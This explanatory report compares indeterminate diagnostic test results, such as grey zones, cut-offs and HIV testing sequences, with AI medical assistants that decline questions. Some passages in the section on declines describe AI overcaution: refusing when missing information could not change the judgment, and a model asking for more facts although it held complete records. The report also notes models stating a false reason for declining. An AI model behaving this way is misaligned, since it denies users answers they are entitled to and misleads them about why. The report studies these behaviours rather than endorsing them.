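# What indeterminate diagnostic results teach about AI medical assistants that decline to answer

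## What are an indeterminate test result and a declined question?

An indeterminate test result is a medical test result that is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. A declined question is one for which an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, does not give the answer or judgment the person asked for. Medical researchers have been classifying indeterminate results since at least the 1980s. Research on declined questions is much newer, and researchers do not yet agree on how to classify them.

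Suppose a nurse needs a tuberculosis test before she starts a hospital job. A laboratory mixes her blood with fragments that imitate proteins of the tuberculosis bacterium and measures how strongly her white blood cells react. The result is "indeterminate", which means that the likelihood of infection "cannot be determined", according to the manufacturer's table, QIAGEN's *QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus test result interpretation*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Clinical Testing Guidance for Tuberculosis* adds that such a result gives no useful information about infection, and that a second blood test or a skin test may help.

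Suppose a man sends an AI assistant a photograph of a brown patch on his shin and asks whether it looks dangerous. The assistant replies that it cannot assess the patch and that he should see a health professional. The photograph may have been too dark, the patch might have puzzled a dermatologist too, or the company behind the assistant may not let it judge skin at all. He cannot tell from the reply which reason applies, and what he should do next depends on it.

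### How a result changes a probability

*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) reprints the counts from a hospital study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. These counts are enough to show all the basic statistics of a test.

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
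| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The figures in this paragraph leave out the middle row. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 130 of 138, or 94%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 497 of 498, or almost 100%. Patients with a result usually want to know how likely it is to be right, which is its *predictive value*. Of the 131 people with a positive scan, 130 had cancer (99%), and of the 505 with a negative scan, 497 did not (98%). Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested, so the same scan would have a lower positive predictive value in a group where bladder cancer is rare.

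These figures look very good because they leave out 111 of the 747 patients. In practice, those patients would still have needed a cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder with a camera. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count them as positives, which lowers the positive predictive value from 99% to 58%.

The *likelihood ratio* copes better with a middle row, because each kind of result can have its own. It measures how much more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. To use it, turn the probability before the test (the prior probability) into odds, and multiply:

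odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the probability stays at 10%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Counting people gives the same answers. Among 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and 900 do not. If a result occurs in 30% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it, 30 people with the disease and 90 without it get that result, so 25% of the 120 people with that result have the disease. If it occurs in 20% of both groups, the counts are 20 and 180, so 10% of the 200 people with that result have the disease.

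Inconclusive scans occurred in 10 of the 148 patients with cancer and in 101 of the 599 without, so the same calculation gives them a likelihood ratio of 0.40. An inconclusive scan thus lowered the probability of cancer from 20% to 9%. This made it fairly informative, but it didn't settle the diagnosis, because a 9% chance of bladder cancer is still too high to send a patient home.

### Kinds of indeterminate result

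The standard accuracy table has only four cells, for positive and negative results in people with and without the disease. Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, complained that investigators either dropped patients who fitted none of the four cells or put them in the wrong one. They proposed a six-cell table and distinguished three kinds of result that are neither positive nor negative. An *uninterpretable* result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum criteria for an adequate test. An *intermediate* result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. An *indeterminate* result, in their narrow sense of the word, has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results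 in diagnostic studies*, treat this last kind as a special case of the intermediate result, which is reasonable, since 1 also lies between the ratios of a negative and a positive result. The inconclusive bladder scans were intermediate, because their likelihood ratio of 0.40 falls between about 0.07 for a negative scan and more than 500 for a positive one.

Shinkins and colleagues mainly divide indeterminate results into invalid and valid ones. A result is invalid if the feature that matters is missing, obstructed or doubtful, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine culture or the bowel hides the appendix during an ultrasound. It is valid if the test worked but the answer fell in the middle. Their examples of valid results include a thyroid needle sample whose cells look partly benign and partly malignant, and a blood level of the heart hormone BNP between 167 and 462 ng/L in a breathless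 patient, which neither establishes heart failure nor rules it out. They would leave invalid results out of the accuracy table and list them separately with their causes, because the cause is sometimes related to the disease. In one study they cite, heavy calcium deposits on a heart valve made the ultrasound image hard to read, so an unreadable image was itself a clue to the valve's condition.

Shinkins and colleagues found that authors use all these words interchangeably. The reporting standard for accuracy studies, set out in the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, uses "indeterminate" for any result that is neither positive nor negative, which is far broader than Simel's definition.

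The nurse's test shows how confusing this can get. Her laboratory also ran two controls on her blood, a positive control with a substance that should make healthy white cells react and a negative control with nothing added. Bi, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Retrospective Performance Analyses of over Two Million U.S. QuantiFERON Blood Sample Results* that 80% to 98% of "indeterminate" reports came from a positive control that had barely reacted, depending on the version of the test and how staff collected the blood. So her "indeterminate" result is uninterpretable in Simel's terms. On the rival test, T-SPOT, the same failure is called "invalid". A table from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services reserves "borderline" for a valid T-SPOT count of five to seven reacting cells, just short of a positive. Yet a question-and-answer sheet from the Los Angeles County Department of Public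 Health groups "indeterminate or borderline results" together and attributes both to failed controls.

From here on, *indeterminate result* means any result that is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. An *uninterpretable result* comes from a test that staff could not perform adequately or could not read. An *intermediate result* is valid and changes the probability of disease, but by less than a positive or negative result would. An *uninformative result* is valid but leaves the probability unchanged. Simel uses "indeterminate" only for this last kind.

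### Kinds of decline

A *decline* is any response in which an assistant does not give the answer or judgment someone asked for. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models, the programs behind such assistants, describes the decision with three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its answer, and how well the question and answer accord with human values. If any score is zero, the model declines fully. The scheme explains the man's trouble well, since he would see much the same reply whichever score was zero.

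Wen and colleagues call all of these cases abstention. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates what a model cannot do from what it should not do, and that distinction matters more for medicine. In this report, *abstention* therefore means only that the system declines because it is too uncertain or lacks information. If it declines because of a rule, whatever it knows, that is a *policy refusal*. The first four causes below lead to abstention.

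| Cause of the decline | Example | Nearest kind of test result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A person reports chest pain and nothing else | Uninterpretable (too little in the sample) |
| Unreadable input | The photograph of the patch is blurred | Uninterpretable (poor image) |
| Conflicting evidence | Two guidelines give different advice | Intermediate or uninformative |
| Question outside the system's competence | A system built for skin problems receives a heart tracing | Uninterpretable (test unsuited to the patient); a loose match |
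| Policy refusal | A rule forbids advice on doses | None |

Missing information resembles a needle biopsy that brought up no cells, but it does not always prevent an answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with scoring systems such as CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so the risk is high whatever else is missing from the record. If the same person has normal blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke, and nobody has checked for diabetes, the total is either 1 or 2, and whether the risk is high depends on the missing diabetes result. In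 general, missing information prevents a judgment only if the lowest possible score is below the threshold and the highest possible score reaches it. Declining in any other case is a mistake, even though information is missing.

When evidence conflicts, the input is complete and legible but supports more than one answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, called ambiguity rejection, in which a classifier withholds a prediction where, for example, two classes overlap, as the test values of healthy and ill people do around a cut-off. For an assistant that draws on medical documents, the conflict may also lie between the documents. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, lists 16 pairs of passages with incompatible advice. One source starts the active phase of labour at 4 cm of cervical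 dilation, another at 5 cm. The disagreement is harmless for a woman at 3 cm or 6 cm, but between 4 and 5 cm the sources differ on whether she is in active labour, which creates a kind of indeterminate zone that nobody set deliberately.

A question outside the system's competence corresponds to what Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection, where a case is too unlike anything in the training data. The closest diagnostic equivalent is an ultrasound that fails to show the appendix. The operator and machine may both be working properly, but the method does not suit the patient. The comparison is loose because a laboratory usually knows beforehand which specimens its test is meant for, whereas people can ask a general assistant anything. Competence can also depend on who is asking. *MAM-AI* recommends that clinicians settle which decisions a nurse-midwife can make and which she must refer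 to a doctor before anyone programs the assistant to decline questions.

A policy refusal has no counterpart among test results. Like an uninformative result, it leaves the probability of disease unchanged, but an uninformative result comes from examining the patient, and a policy refusal need not involve any examination. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, the system may decline even when the question is answerable and the model is fully confident. A laboratory can also refuse to run a test without a doctor's order, but that refusal produces no result to interpret.

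The reason an assistant gives for declining also doesn't always reveal the cause. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals from 16 models by their stated grounds: lack of ability, the provider's policy, ethics, or none. Two people who coded a sample of 100 replies agreed on the stated ground every time, so the stated ground is easy to identify. Most of the models cited ethics. However, the prompts were harmful requests rather than health questions, and a model can say it is unable to answer when a rule caused the refusal.

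### When a second try helps

The cause determines whether trying again is likely to help. Retesting often helps when a tuberculosis test's controls fail. Bi and colleagues found that a second specimen gave a clear positive or negative in 64% of 416 retests within 30 days, and in 77% of 377 later ones. Some of the rest may come from patients whose immune cells respond weakly to everything, and a third specimen is unlikely to give them a clear result. Of the early retests, 14% were positive, twice the rate among all samples. A failed control may be a sign that infection is more likely, or doctors may have chosen to retest the people they were already worried about.

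When a valid result falls near the cut-off, by contrast, Shinkins and colleagues expect a repeat test to give the same result, apart from random variation. That variation is large in the QuantiFERON test, and the manufacturer sets a single cut-off at 0.35 units with no borderline zone, so people near the cut-off keep switching between positive and negative, and a repeat leaves the doubt unresolved. *A detailed analysis of borderline results in the QuantiFERON-TB Gold-Plus assay* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 such people through five tests each without treatment, and 7 of them switched at least once. One tested positive twice, negative twice and then positive again. The group was small and hardly random, but Bi and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger dataset. About 60% of retests within 30 days were negative when only one of the two tuberculosis tubes had been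 weakly positive, compared with 4% when both had been strongly positive.

The same is true when an assistant declines a question. If it couldn't read a photograph, a sharper one may help, and if it lacked information, one more fact may be enough. If the evidence conflicts, asking again doesn't change the evidence, but it may well change the reply, because language models generate text partly at random. In that case, an answer on the second attempt deserves about as much trust as the result of that patient's fifth test.

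Models can also treat a hard case as an incomplete one. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician, because a choice between answering and abstaining merges the last two. One model, Qwen, received the complete record of each simulated patient but still requested more information in half of 50 cases. The requests were not absurd, since the researchers had not told Qwen that the records were complete.

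If a question is beyond the system's competence, the user needs a different system or a person, while a better photograph or a fuller history won't resolve a policy refusal. Causes can also coincide, which is why von Recum and colleagues abandoned mutually exclusive categories. If the man's photograph is blurred and a rule also bars the assistant from judging skin, a reply that mentions only the blur leads him to take a second picture that the assistant still can't assess.

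## How do laboratories decide which results are indeterminate?

Many laboratory tests measure an amount, such as the level of an enzyme in the blood. To classify a result as positive or negative, someone has to choose a *cut-off*, the value that separates negative results from positive ones. The manufacturer usually chooses it and prints it in the test's instructions. Some tests have two cut-offs, and the laboratory reports any value between them as neither positive nor negative. This range is the *indeterminate zone*, which researchers often call the grey zone.

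### Why one cut-off is often not enough

Creatine kinase is a muscle enzyme. Women who carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys, tend to have more of it in their blood than other women. But some carriers have low levels and some non-carriers have high ones. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) uses measurements from 75 carriers and 134 non-carriers to show how this overlap affects diagnosis. If you pick one woman at random from each group, the carrier has the higher level 87% of the time. The figure would be 50% for a useless test and 100% for one with no overlap, which is extremely rare.

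A single cut-off has to fall within the overlap. Lowering it identifies more carriers but also mislabels more non-carriers as carriers, and raising it does the reverse. The cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity classifies 83% of these women correctly.

Diagnostic errors cluster around the cut-off. Landsheer (2016) explains this in *Interval of Uncertainty* with two curves that show how common each test value is among sick people and among healthy people. Where the curves cross, the value is equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A diagnosis based on a value near the crossing is little better than chance, but nearly everyone with a value far from it belongs to the same group.

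With two cut-offs, the doctor can rule the disease out below the lower one, rule it in above the upper one, and look for more information in between. This indeterminate zone can be very wide. Shinkins and colleagues cite a blood test for sepsis in newborns that measures the protein procalcitonin. A level below 0.5 µg/L counts as no sepsis, and a level above 20 µg/L, 40 times as high, counts as sepsis. How much of the overlap the zone should cover depends on how bad it is to miss the disease and how bad to treat a healthy person.

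Landsheer uses the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) to show the harm that a single cut-off can do. The test reduced deaths from prostate cancer, but it also led to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment. Landsheer thinks an indeterminate zone could have prevented these, which is probably too hopeful, because some of the unnecessary diagnoses are of real cancers that would never have caused trouble, and a man with such a cancer can have a PSA level well above any zone.

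### Measurement error near a cut-off

Test results from sick and healthy people would overlap even if laboratories measured perfectly. Measurement error also means that two measurements of the same specimen can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off when its true value is close to it.

*Use of Gray Zone in IVD Tests*, by Ng and Hshieh, two statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), illustrates this with five invented specimens and a test whose cut-off is 1.00. One specimen first measures 0.98, which is negative, then 1.09 and 1.12. Another measures 1.02, then 0.94, then 1.07.

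Under one rule, a value below 0.90 is negative and a value of 1.00 or more is positive. If the value is between 0.90 and 0.99, the laboratory measures the specimen twice more and reports a positive if at least one new value reaches 1.00, and a negative otherwise. One specimen that first measured 0.98 was reported as positive because a repeat measurement reached 1.00. A value in this range only triggers retesting, so the patient never receives an indeterminate result.

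Suppose measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without retesting, a specimen with a true value of 1.05 tests negative 16% of the time, and one with a true value of 0.95 tests positive just as often. Under the retest rule, the higher specimen tests negative less than 1% of the time, but the lower one tests positive 36% of the time. The rule makes positives more likely because the laboratory retests only values just below the cut-off, and one high value out of two is enough for a positive result.

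Ng and Hshieh also describe the opposite rule, which is common in tests that screen donated blood. The laboratory retests only initially positive specimens and reports a negative if both new values are below 1.00. With the same measurement error, the lower specimen comes out positive only 5% of the time, while the higher one comes out negative 18% of the time. Both rules use two extra measurements, so the choice depends on which error is worse.

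Retesting can't remove the overlap, though. If a laboratory measured a woman's creatine kinase a hundred times and took the average, it would know her level almost exactly but might still not know whether she was a carrier.

### Three ways to set the zone

Landsheer compares three methods for choosing the two cut-offs. The methods start from different requirements and can produce indeterminate zones of very different widths for the same test.

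In the *two-graph ROC* (receiver operating characteristic) method, the laboratory first chooses a target sensitivity and specificity, usually 90% or 95%. It then calculates both figures for every possible cut-off and plots them as two curves. With a target of 95%, the lower cut-off goes where the sensitivity is 95%, so that only 5% of people with the disease have results below it. The upper cut-off goes where the specificity is 95%, so that only 5% of people without the disease have results above it. If a single cut-off reaches both targets, the laboratory doesn't need an indeterminate zone.

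For creatine kinase, this method leaves 53% of the women undecided. Landsheer's figures imply the following split:

| Level of creatine kinase | Of 100 carriers | Of 100 non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper cut-off | 64 | 5 |
| Between the cut-offs | 31 | 65 |
| Below the lower cut-off | 5 | 30 |

For results outside the zone, the method's sensitivity and specificity are both below the 95% minimum its developers claimed. Only 35 of the 100 non-carriers get a result, and 5 of those results are wrong, so the specificity among women with a result is 86%. The sensitivity is 64 out of 69, or 93%. The 5% error rate is a share of all 100 non-carriers, including the 65 who get no result.

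The *grey zone* method comes from Coste and Pouchot (2003), in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*. It starts from what the doctor needs to know. The laboratory estimates how likely the disease is before the test, then decides how likely it must be after a positive result and how unlikely after a negative one. Landsheer goes through their example, a blood test for iron deficiency in children:

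1. Before the test, 10% of the children are deficient, which is odds of 1 to 9.
2. Missing a deficient child has severe consequences, so after a negative result the probability must be no more than 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Treating a child who isn't deficient does little harm, so after a positive result a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, is enough.
3. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratios that the test needs. These are at least (7/3) ÷ (1/9) = 21 for a positive result and at most (1/999) ÷ (1/9) = 0.009 for a negative one.
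4. A test with those likelihood ratios has a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 95%. From here the laboratory places the two cut-offs as in the two-graph method.

In a sample of 210 children, this put every reading from 23 to 28 in the zone and left 185 of the children (88%) undecided. The share is so high because the blood test is only moderately good and the requirement to miss no more than one deficient child per 1,000 negative results is very strict. The two-graph method left 72% of the same children undecided.

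This method also falls short of its targets. In the carrier example, Landsheer aimed for a 95% probability of being a carrier after a positive result and 5% after a negative one, but got 90% and 7%. The calculation in step 4 assumes that one cut-off reaches the required sensitivity and specificity together, but the method uses a different cut-off for each.

Landsheer's own method, the *uncertain interval*, starts at the point where the two curves cross. The laboratory widens a zone around that point for as long as a diagnosis within the zone would be barely better than chance. By default, it stops when a cut-off at the crossing would have a sensitivity and specificity of 55% for the people inside the zone. In the iron example, only readings of 25 and 26 fell in the zone, which made the results of 39% of the children indeterminate.

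The table compares the methods for creatine kinase. For the uncertain interval, Landsheer used 60% instead of the default.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Undecided | Correct, of women with a result | Correct, of all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | Highest combined sensitivity and specificity | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| Two-graph ROC | Sensitivity and specificity of 95% | 53% | 89% | 42% |
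| Grey zone | Probability of 95% after a positive and 5% after a negative | 42% | 89% | 51% |
| Uncertain interval | Sensitivity and specificity of 60% inside the zone | 20% | 85% | 68% |

The figures for the uncertain interval are probably a little too low. The single cut-off classifies 83 of every 100 women correctly. Twenty of the 100 fall in the uncertain interval, where the cut-off is right for 60% of them, or 12 women. The other 71 correct results are therefore among the 80 women outside the interval, an accuracy of 89%. If this is right, the uncertain interval method is about as accurate as the other two and leaves far fewer women without an answer.

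But it isn't the best choice everywhere. A laboratory that uses it can't choose the accuracy of the results outside the zone, and Biswas, another FDA statistician, points out in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* that people can tolerate more uncertainty in some settings than in others. The two-graph method is simple, but its 95% target is arbitrary and isn't based on what happens to the patient afterwards.

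Only the grey zone method takes the consequences into account, which requires an estimate of how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose a doctor wants the probability of disease to be 95% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. Landsheer calculated that if 10% of patients have the disease, the test needs a specificity of 99.7% but a sensitivity of only 53%. If 90% have it, the two figures are reversed. A laboratory that serves both a screening programme and a specialist clinic would therefore need two zones for the same test, and would have to know where each specimen came from. A disease's prevalence in the whole population is a poor guide for a clinic, because most patients there have symptoms or a referral.

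Biswas says that a company should fix its cut-offs before the study that measures the test's accuracy, whichever method it uses to choose them. To see why, suppose that the first three of Ng and Hshieh's five specimens come from infected people and the other two don't. With the cut-off at 1.00, the test misses all three infections and gives two false positives. Lowering the cut-off to 0.90 removes the misses and adds no false positives, so 0.90 looks ideal, but only because it suits these five specimens. Accuracy figures from the same data would be too high. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that the risk of this overestimate is greatest in small studies. A second study would solve the problem, but Ng and Hshieh consider it impractical to require one every time, and they leave open how to correct for the bias.

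### How indeterminate results change the accuracy figures

When a test has an indeterminate zone, researchers must decide how to handle the results in it when they calculate sensitivity and specificity. CT urography, the scan for bladder cancer, gave no clear result for 111 of 747 patients (15%). The next table shows four ways of handling these results. Shinkins and colleagues give the figures for leaving them out and for counting them as positive, and the figures for the other two methods follow from the same counts.

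| Treatment of the 111 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% | 98% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Counted as errors | 88% | 83% | 56% | 97% |

The scans are the same in every row, but the specificity is either nearly 100% or 83%, and the positive predictive value ranges from 56% to 99%. Specificity varied even more in a study of MRI scans for torn knee cartilage that Shinkins and colleagues cite. Radiologists graded each scan on a five-point scale, and the specificity ranged from 47% to 94%, depending on which grades the researchers counted as positive.

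Shinkins and colleagues argue that the calculation should match what doctors will do with the result, which is why they count the unclear bladder scans as positive. Biswas gives a formula for when it makes sense to treat people with an intermediate result as well as those with a positive one. It is worthwhile if the probability of disease before the test is higher than

1 ÷ (1 + benefit-to-harm ratio × likelihood ratio of the intermediate result)

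The benefit here comes from treating a sick person, and the harm from treating a healthy one. The unclear bladder scans had a likelihood ratio of 0.40. If the benefit of finding a cancer is ten times the harm of a needless cystoscopy, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.40), or 20%. About 20% of these patients had cancer, so at that ratio it would be about equally good to count the unclear scans as positive or negative. Most people would probably value finding a cancer more than that, which supports counting them as positive.

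The FDA advises companies not to discard such results. In its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), it warns that leaving out "equivocal" results will probably bias the accuracy figures. It defines an equivocal result as any that the test, used according to its instructions, classifies as something other than positive or negative. One option is to publish two sets of figures, counting equivocal results as positive in one and negative in the other. For the bladder scan, this would show a sensitivity between 88% and 95% and a specificity between 83% and 100%. The FDA adds that this may not suit every test and that companies should consult its statisticians. It also recommends reporting how many results were unclear for any reason, including missing and unreadable ones, separately for people with and without the disease.

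Biswas doubts that sensitivity and specificity are the right measures for a test with three possible results. She prefers a table that gives, for each result, the share of patients who get it, their probability of disease and the likelihood ratio. This information is also closer to what a patient wants to know. For the bladder scan, about 18% of patients get a positive result, and 99% of them have cancer; 15% get an unclear result, and 9% of them have cancer; and 68% get a negative result, and 2% of them have cancer.

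The strictest approach counts every indeterminate result as an error. Its name, *intention to diagnose*, reflects the idea that a study should account for everyone whom the test was meant to diagnose. Pavlou and colleagues set it out in a table with three rows and two columns, known as a 3×2 table:

| Test result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | True positive | False positive |
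| Indeterminate | Counts as a false negative | Counts as a false positive |
| Negative | False negative | True negative |

Researchers use this approach for uninterpretable results as well as intermediate ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions*, a study of lung biopsies, counts specimens with too little tissue as errors. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, which pools data on CT scans of the heart's arteries, also counts scans that gave no diagnosis as errors.

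Intention to diagnose lowers the accuracy figures. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of heart CT studies that measured accuracy by how often the scan ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. The score was 0.93 under intention to diagnose and between 0.96 and 0.99 under other approaches. Ma, Suri and Chu reanalysed 26 of those studies in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (2014), using a statistical model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. Their estimates were close to those from leaving the unreadable scans out, and higher than those from intention to diagnose. Stahlmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that intention to diagnose is substantially biased.

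The disagreement is partly about what the figures are for. Someone who wants to know how well radiologists interpret readable scans will find intention to diagnose too harsh, because it counts a missing diagnosis as a wrong one. Someone deciding whether to send patients for the scan needs to know how many will come back with a correct answer, so leaving out patients with unreadable scans is worse. Heart scans are also a poor case for treating unreadable results as ordinary missing data, because calcium deposits in the arteries often make the scans unreadable, and people with diseased arteries tend to have more calcium.

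In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for a new heart valve, radiologists could not evaluate 78 of 285 arteries. The scan had a positive predictive value of 56% and an overall accuracy of 87% when the analysis excluded those arteries, but 27% and 66% when it included them. The negative predictive value was 95% either way, so a clear negative remained useful.

Many studies don't give readers enough information to make such comparisons. Shinkins and colleagues gathered 22 reviews that had checked accuracy studies against a standard reporting checklist. Only 400 of the 1,156 studies (35%) had reported indeterminate and missing results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the checklist differently. In a review of heart CT that Landsheer cites, 109 of 120 studies had scans that could not be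 evaluated, but only 26 gave enough detail to fill in a 3×2 table.

### How a wide zone can flatter a test

A company can raise a test's accuracy figures by widening the indeterminate zone. The two-graph method raised the accuracy of the carrier test from 83% to 89%, but more than half of the women got no answer. A test that gave results only for the few most obvious patients could be right almost every time. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that such accuracy figures are valid only for values outside the zone, and that studies that don't make this clear heavily overestimate the test's performance.

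The usual reply is to publish the *test yield* beside the accuracy. Test yield is the share of valid tests that give either a positive or a negative result. It is 85% (636 out of 747) for the bladder scan and 47% for the carrier test with the two-graph zone. Publishing that 47% next to the carrier test's accuracy of 89% shows readers that the test leaves more than half of the cases undecided.

Reporting the yield alongside sensitivity and specificity works only if people read it. Shinkins and colleagues worry that doctors will overlook this unfamiliar statistic and remember the other two. Reviews that pool several studies usually leave the yield out, so even when a company reports it, only the flattering figures may reach the people who write guidelines.

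*Effectiveness* combines the two in one number, the share of all patients who get a correct result. For the bladder scan it is 627 out of 747, or 84%, compared with 99% accuracy when unclear scans are left out. Landsheer calls the same quantity net yield. A company can't raise it by widening the indeterminate zone, because moving a correct result into the zone lowers effectiveness and moving a wrong one leaves it unchanged.

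But effectiveness has the opposite flaw. It counts an indeterminate result as no better than a wrong one, so it always favours having no indeterminate zone. For creatine kinase, the single cut-off has an effectiveness of 83% and the two-graph method 42%, even though the single cut-off gives 17 of every 100 women a wrong answer and the two-graph method only 5. Yield and accuracy therefore need to be reported together, because neither high accuracy nor high effectiveness alone shows whether the zone is the right width.

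How wide an indeterminate zone patients can accept also depends on whether a better test can follow. Biswas describes a test for narrowed heart arteries that measures pressure inside the artery without a drug. Doctors treat the narrowing if the reading is 0.85 or lower and hold off if it is 0.94 or higher. Between those values, they give adenosine, a drug that widens the blood vessels, and take the slower and more expensive measurement that serves as the reference standard. These patients have a longer procedure but still get an answer. A zone that left as many patients without an answer would be much harder to justify if no better test were available.

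## How do laboratories report indeterminate results, and what follows?

A patient whose artery pressure reading falls in the grey zone gets a second measurement during the same procedure, but most people with an indeterminate result are at home when it arrives. What happens next depends on how the laboratory words its report and whether anyone acts on it. Laboratories have worked out how to handle indeterminate results in detail for some tests, such as the HIV test, but much less well for others, such as genetic tests for inherited disease.

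### HIV: up to three tests in a fixed order

Laboratories in the United States look for HIV in up to three steps:

1. A *screening immunoassay* detects antibodies to both types of the virus, HIV-1 and HIV-2. It also detects p24, a protein of HIV-1 that appears in the blood before antibodies do. If the test is nonreactive, the laboratory reports a negative and stops.
2. If it is reactive, an *antibody differentiation test* shows which type of HIV the antibodies match. This test can also come out negative or indeterminate.
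3. In that case, a *nucleic acid test* looks for the virus's own genetic material, its RNA.

An indeterminate result at step 2 has two possible explanations. The person may have caught HIV so recently that antibodies are only starting to form, a stage when people are more likely to infect a partner. Or the screening test may have reacted to something else, and the person doesn't have HIV.

The Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) publishes standard wording for reporting each combination of HIV test results. The table gives the main wordings, all for people with a reactive screening test, from APHL's *Suggested Reporting Language for the HIV Laboratory Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (2025).

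| Antibody test | RNA test | Wording of the report | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 positive | Unnecessary | "Laboratory evidence of HIV-1 infection is present" | Medical care and counselling |
| Negative or indeterminate | HIV-1 RNA found | Evidence of infection "consistent with an acute HIV-1 infection" | The same, immediately |
| Negative or HIV-1 indeterminate | No HIV-1 RNA | Antibodies "were not confirmed" and RNA "was not detected" | Counts as negative; new specimen if recent exposure is suspected |
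| HIV-2 indeterminate | No HIV-1 RNA; HIV-2 RNA not tested | As above, plus "HIV-2 inconclusive" | A further test for HIV-2, or the whole sequence again in two to four weeks |
| Negative or indeterminate | Invalid or not done | "Inconclusive" | New specimen and the whole sequence again |

A laboratory may send out a preliminary report before it finishes testing. APHL asks that this report list each result so far, the results still pending and the tests still needed. The overall interpretation belongs in the final report. A doctor who reads "reactive" on a preliminary report can therefore see that it isn't yet a diagnosis.

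APHL also strongly recommends against reporting the individual bands from Geenius, an antibody test whose software combines a pattern of six bands into a single interpretation. Nobody has linked particular patterns to stages of the disease, and the manufacturer measured the test's accuracy only for the combined interpretation, so reporting the bands would make the doubt look better explained than it is. If the controls fail on a rival test, VioOne, the manufacturer instructs laboratories to retest the specimen before reporting anything.

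The wording isn't meant for people who take drugs to prevent HIV infection, because these drugs can suppress both the antibodies and the virus, but the laboratory often doesn't know who takes them. Responsibility can also become unclear when different laboratories run different steps. APHL encourages the referring laboratory to combine the results in one report. If it can't, the doctor receives several reports and may have to interpret them alone.

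### Reflex testing or a second visit

The sequence works best when each step starts automatically. A *reflex test* is a second test that the laboratory runs automatically when the first gives a specified result. The antibody test is often a reflex test, but the RNA test often isn't, because many laboratories need a different kind of blood tube for it, so the patient has to come back.

*A streamlined algorithm for better HIV testing*, by Tolan, Heger and Horowitz, reports that 69% to 84% of antibody tests at their hospitals in Boston were inconclusive in people whose screening test was positive for the first time. Between 26% and 29% of those inconclusive results never led to an RNA test, so about one in five people with a first positive screen never got a final answer. When the RNA test did happen, it could take more than 40 days on average. Most inconclusive results were false alarms, since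 most of the people tested were at low risk, but the few with a new infection could have passed it on while they waited. These are internal figures from a few institutions, so other hospitals may do better or worse.

Tolan and colleagues would drop the antibody test and go straight from the screening test to the RNA test, on the same tube of blood. This would be faster, but it could miss some controllers, the few people with HIV who keep the virus at very low levels without treatment, because they can have too little RNA to detect. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want more research on it. A test for HIV-1 RNA also can't detect HIV-2, which is rare in the United States. For certain situations, such as symptoms after a recent exposure, APHL describes a compromise in which the RNA test comes second and the antibody test follows if no RNA is detected. This order diagnoses new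 infections sooner and can still detect controllers.

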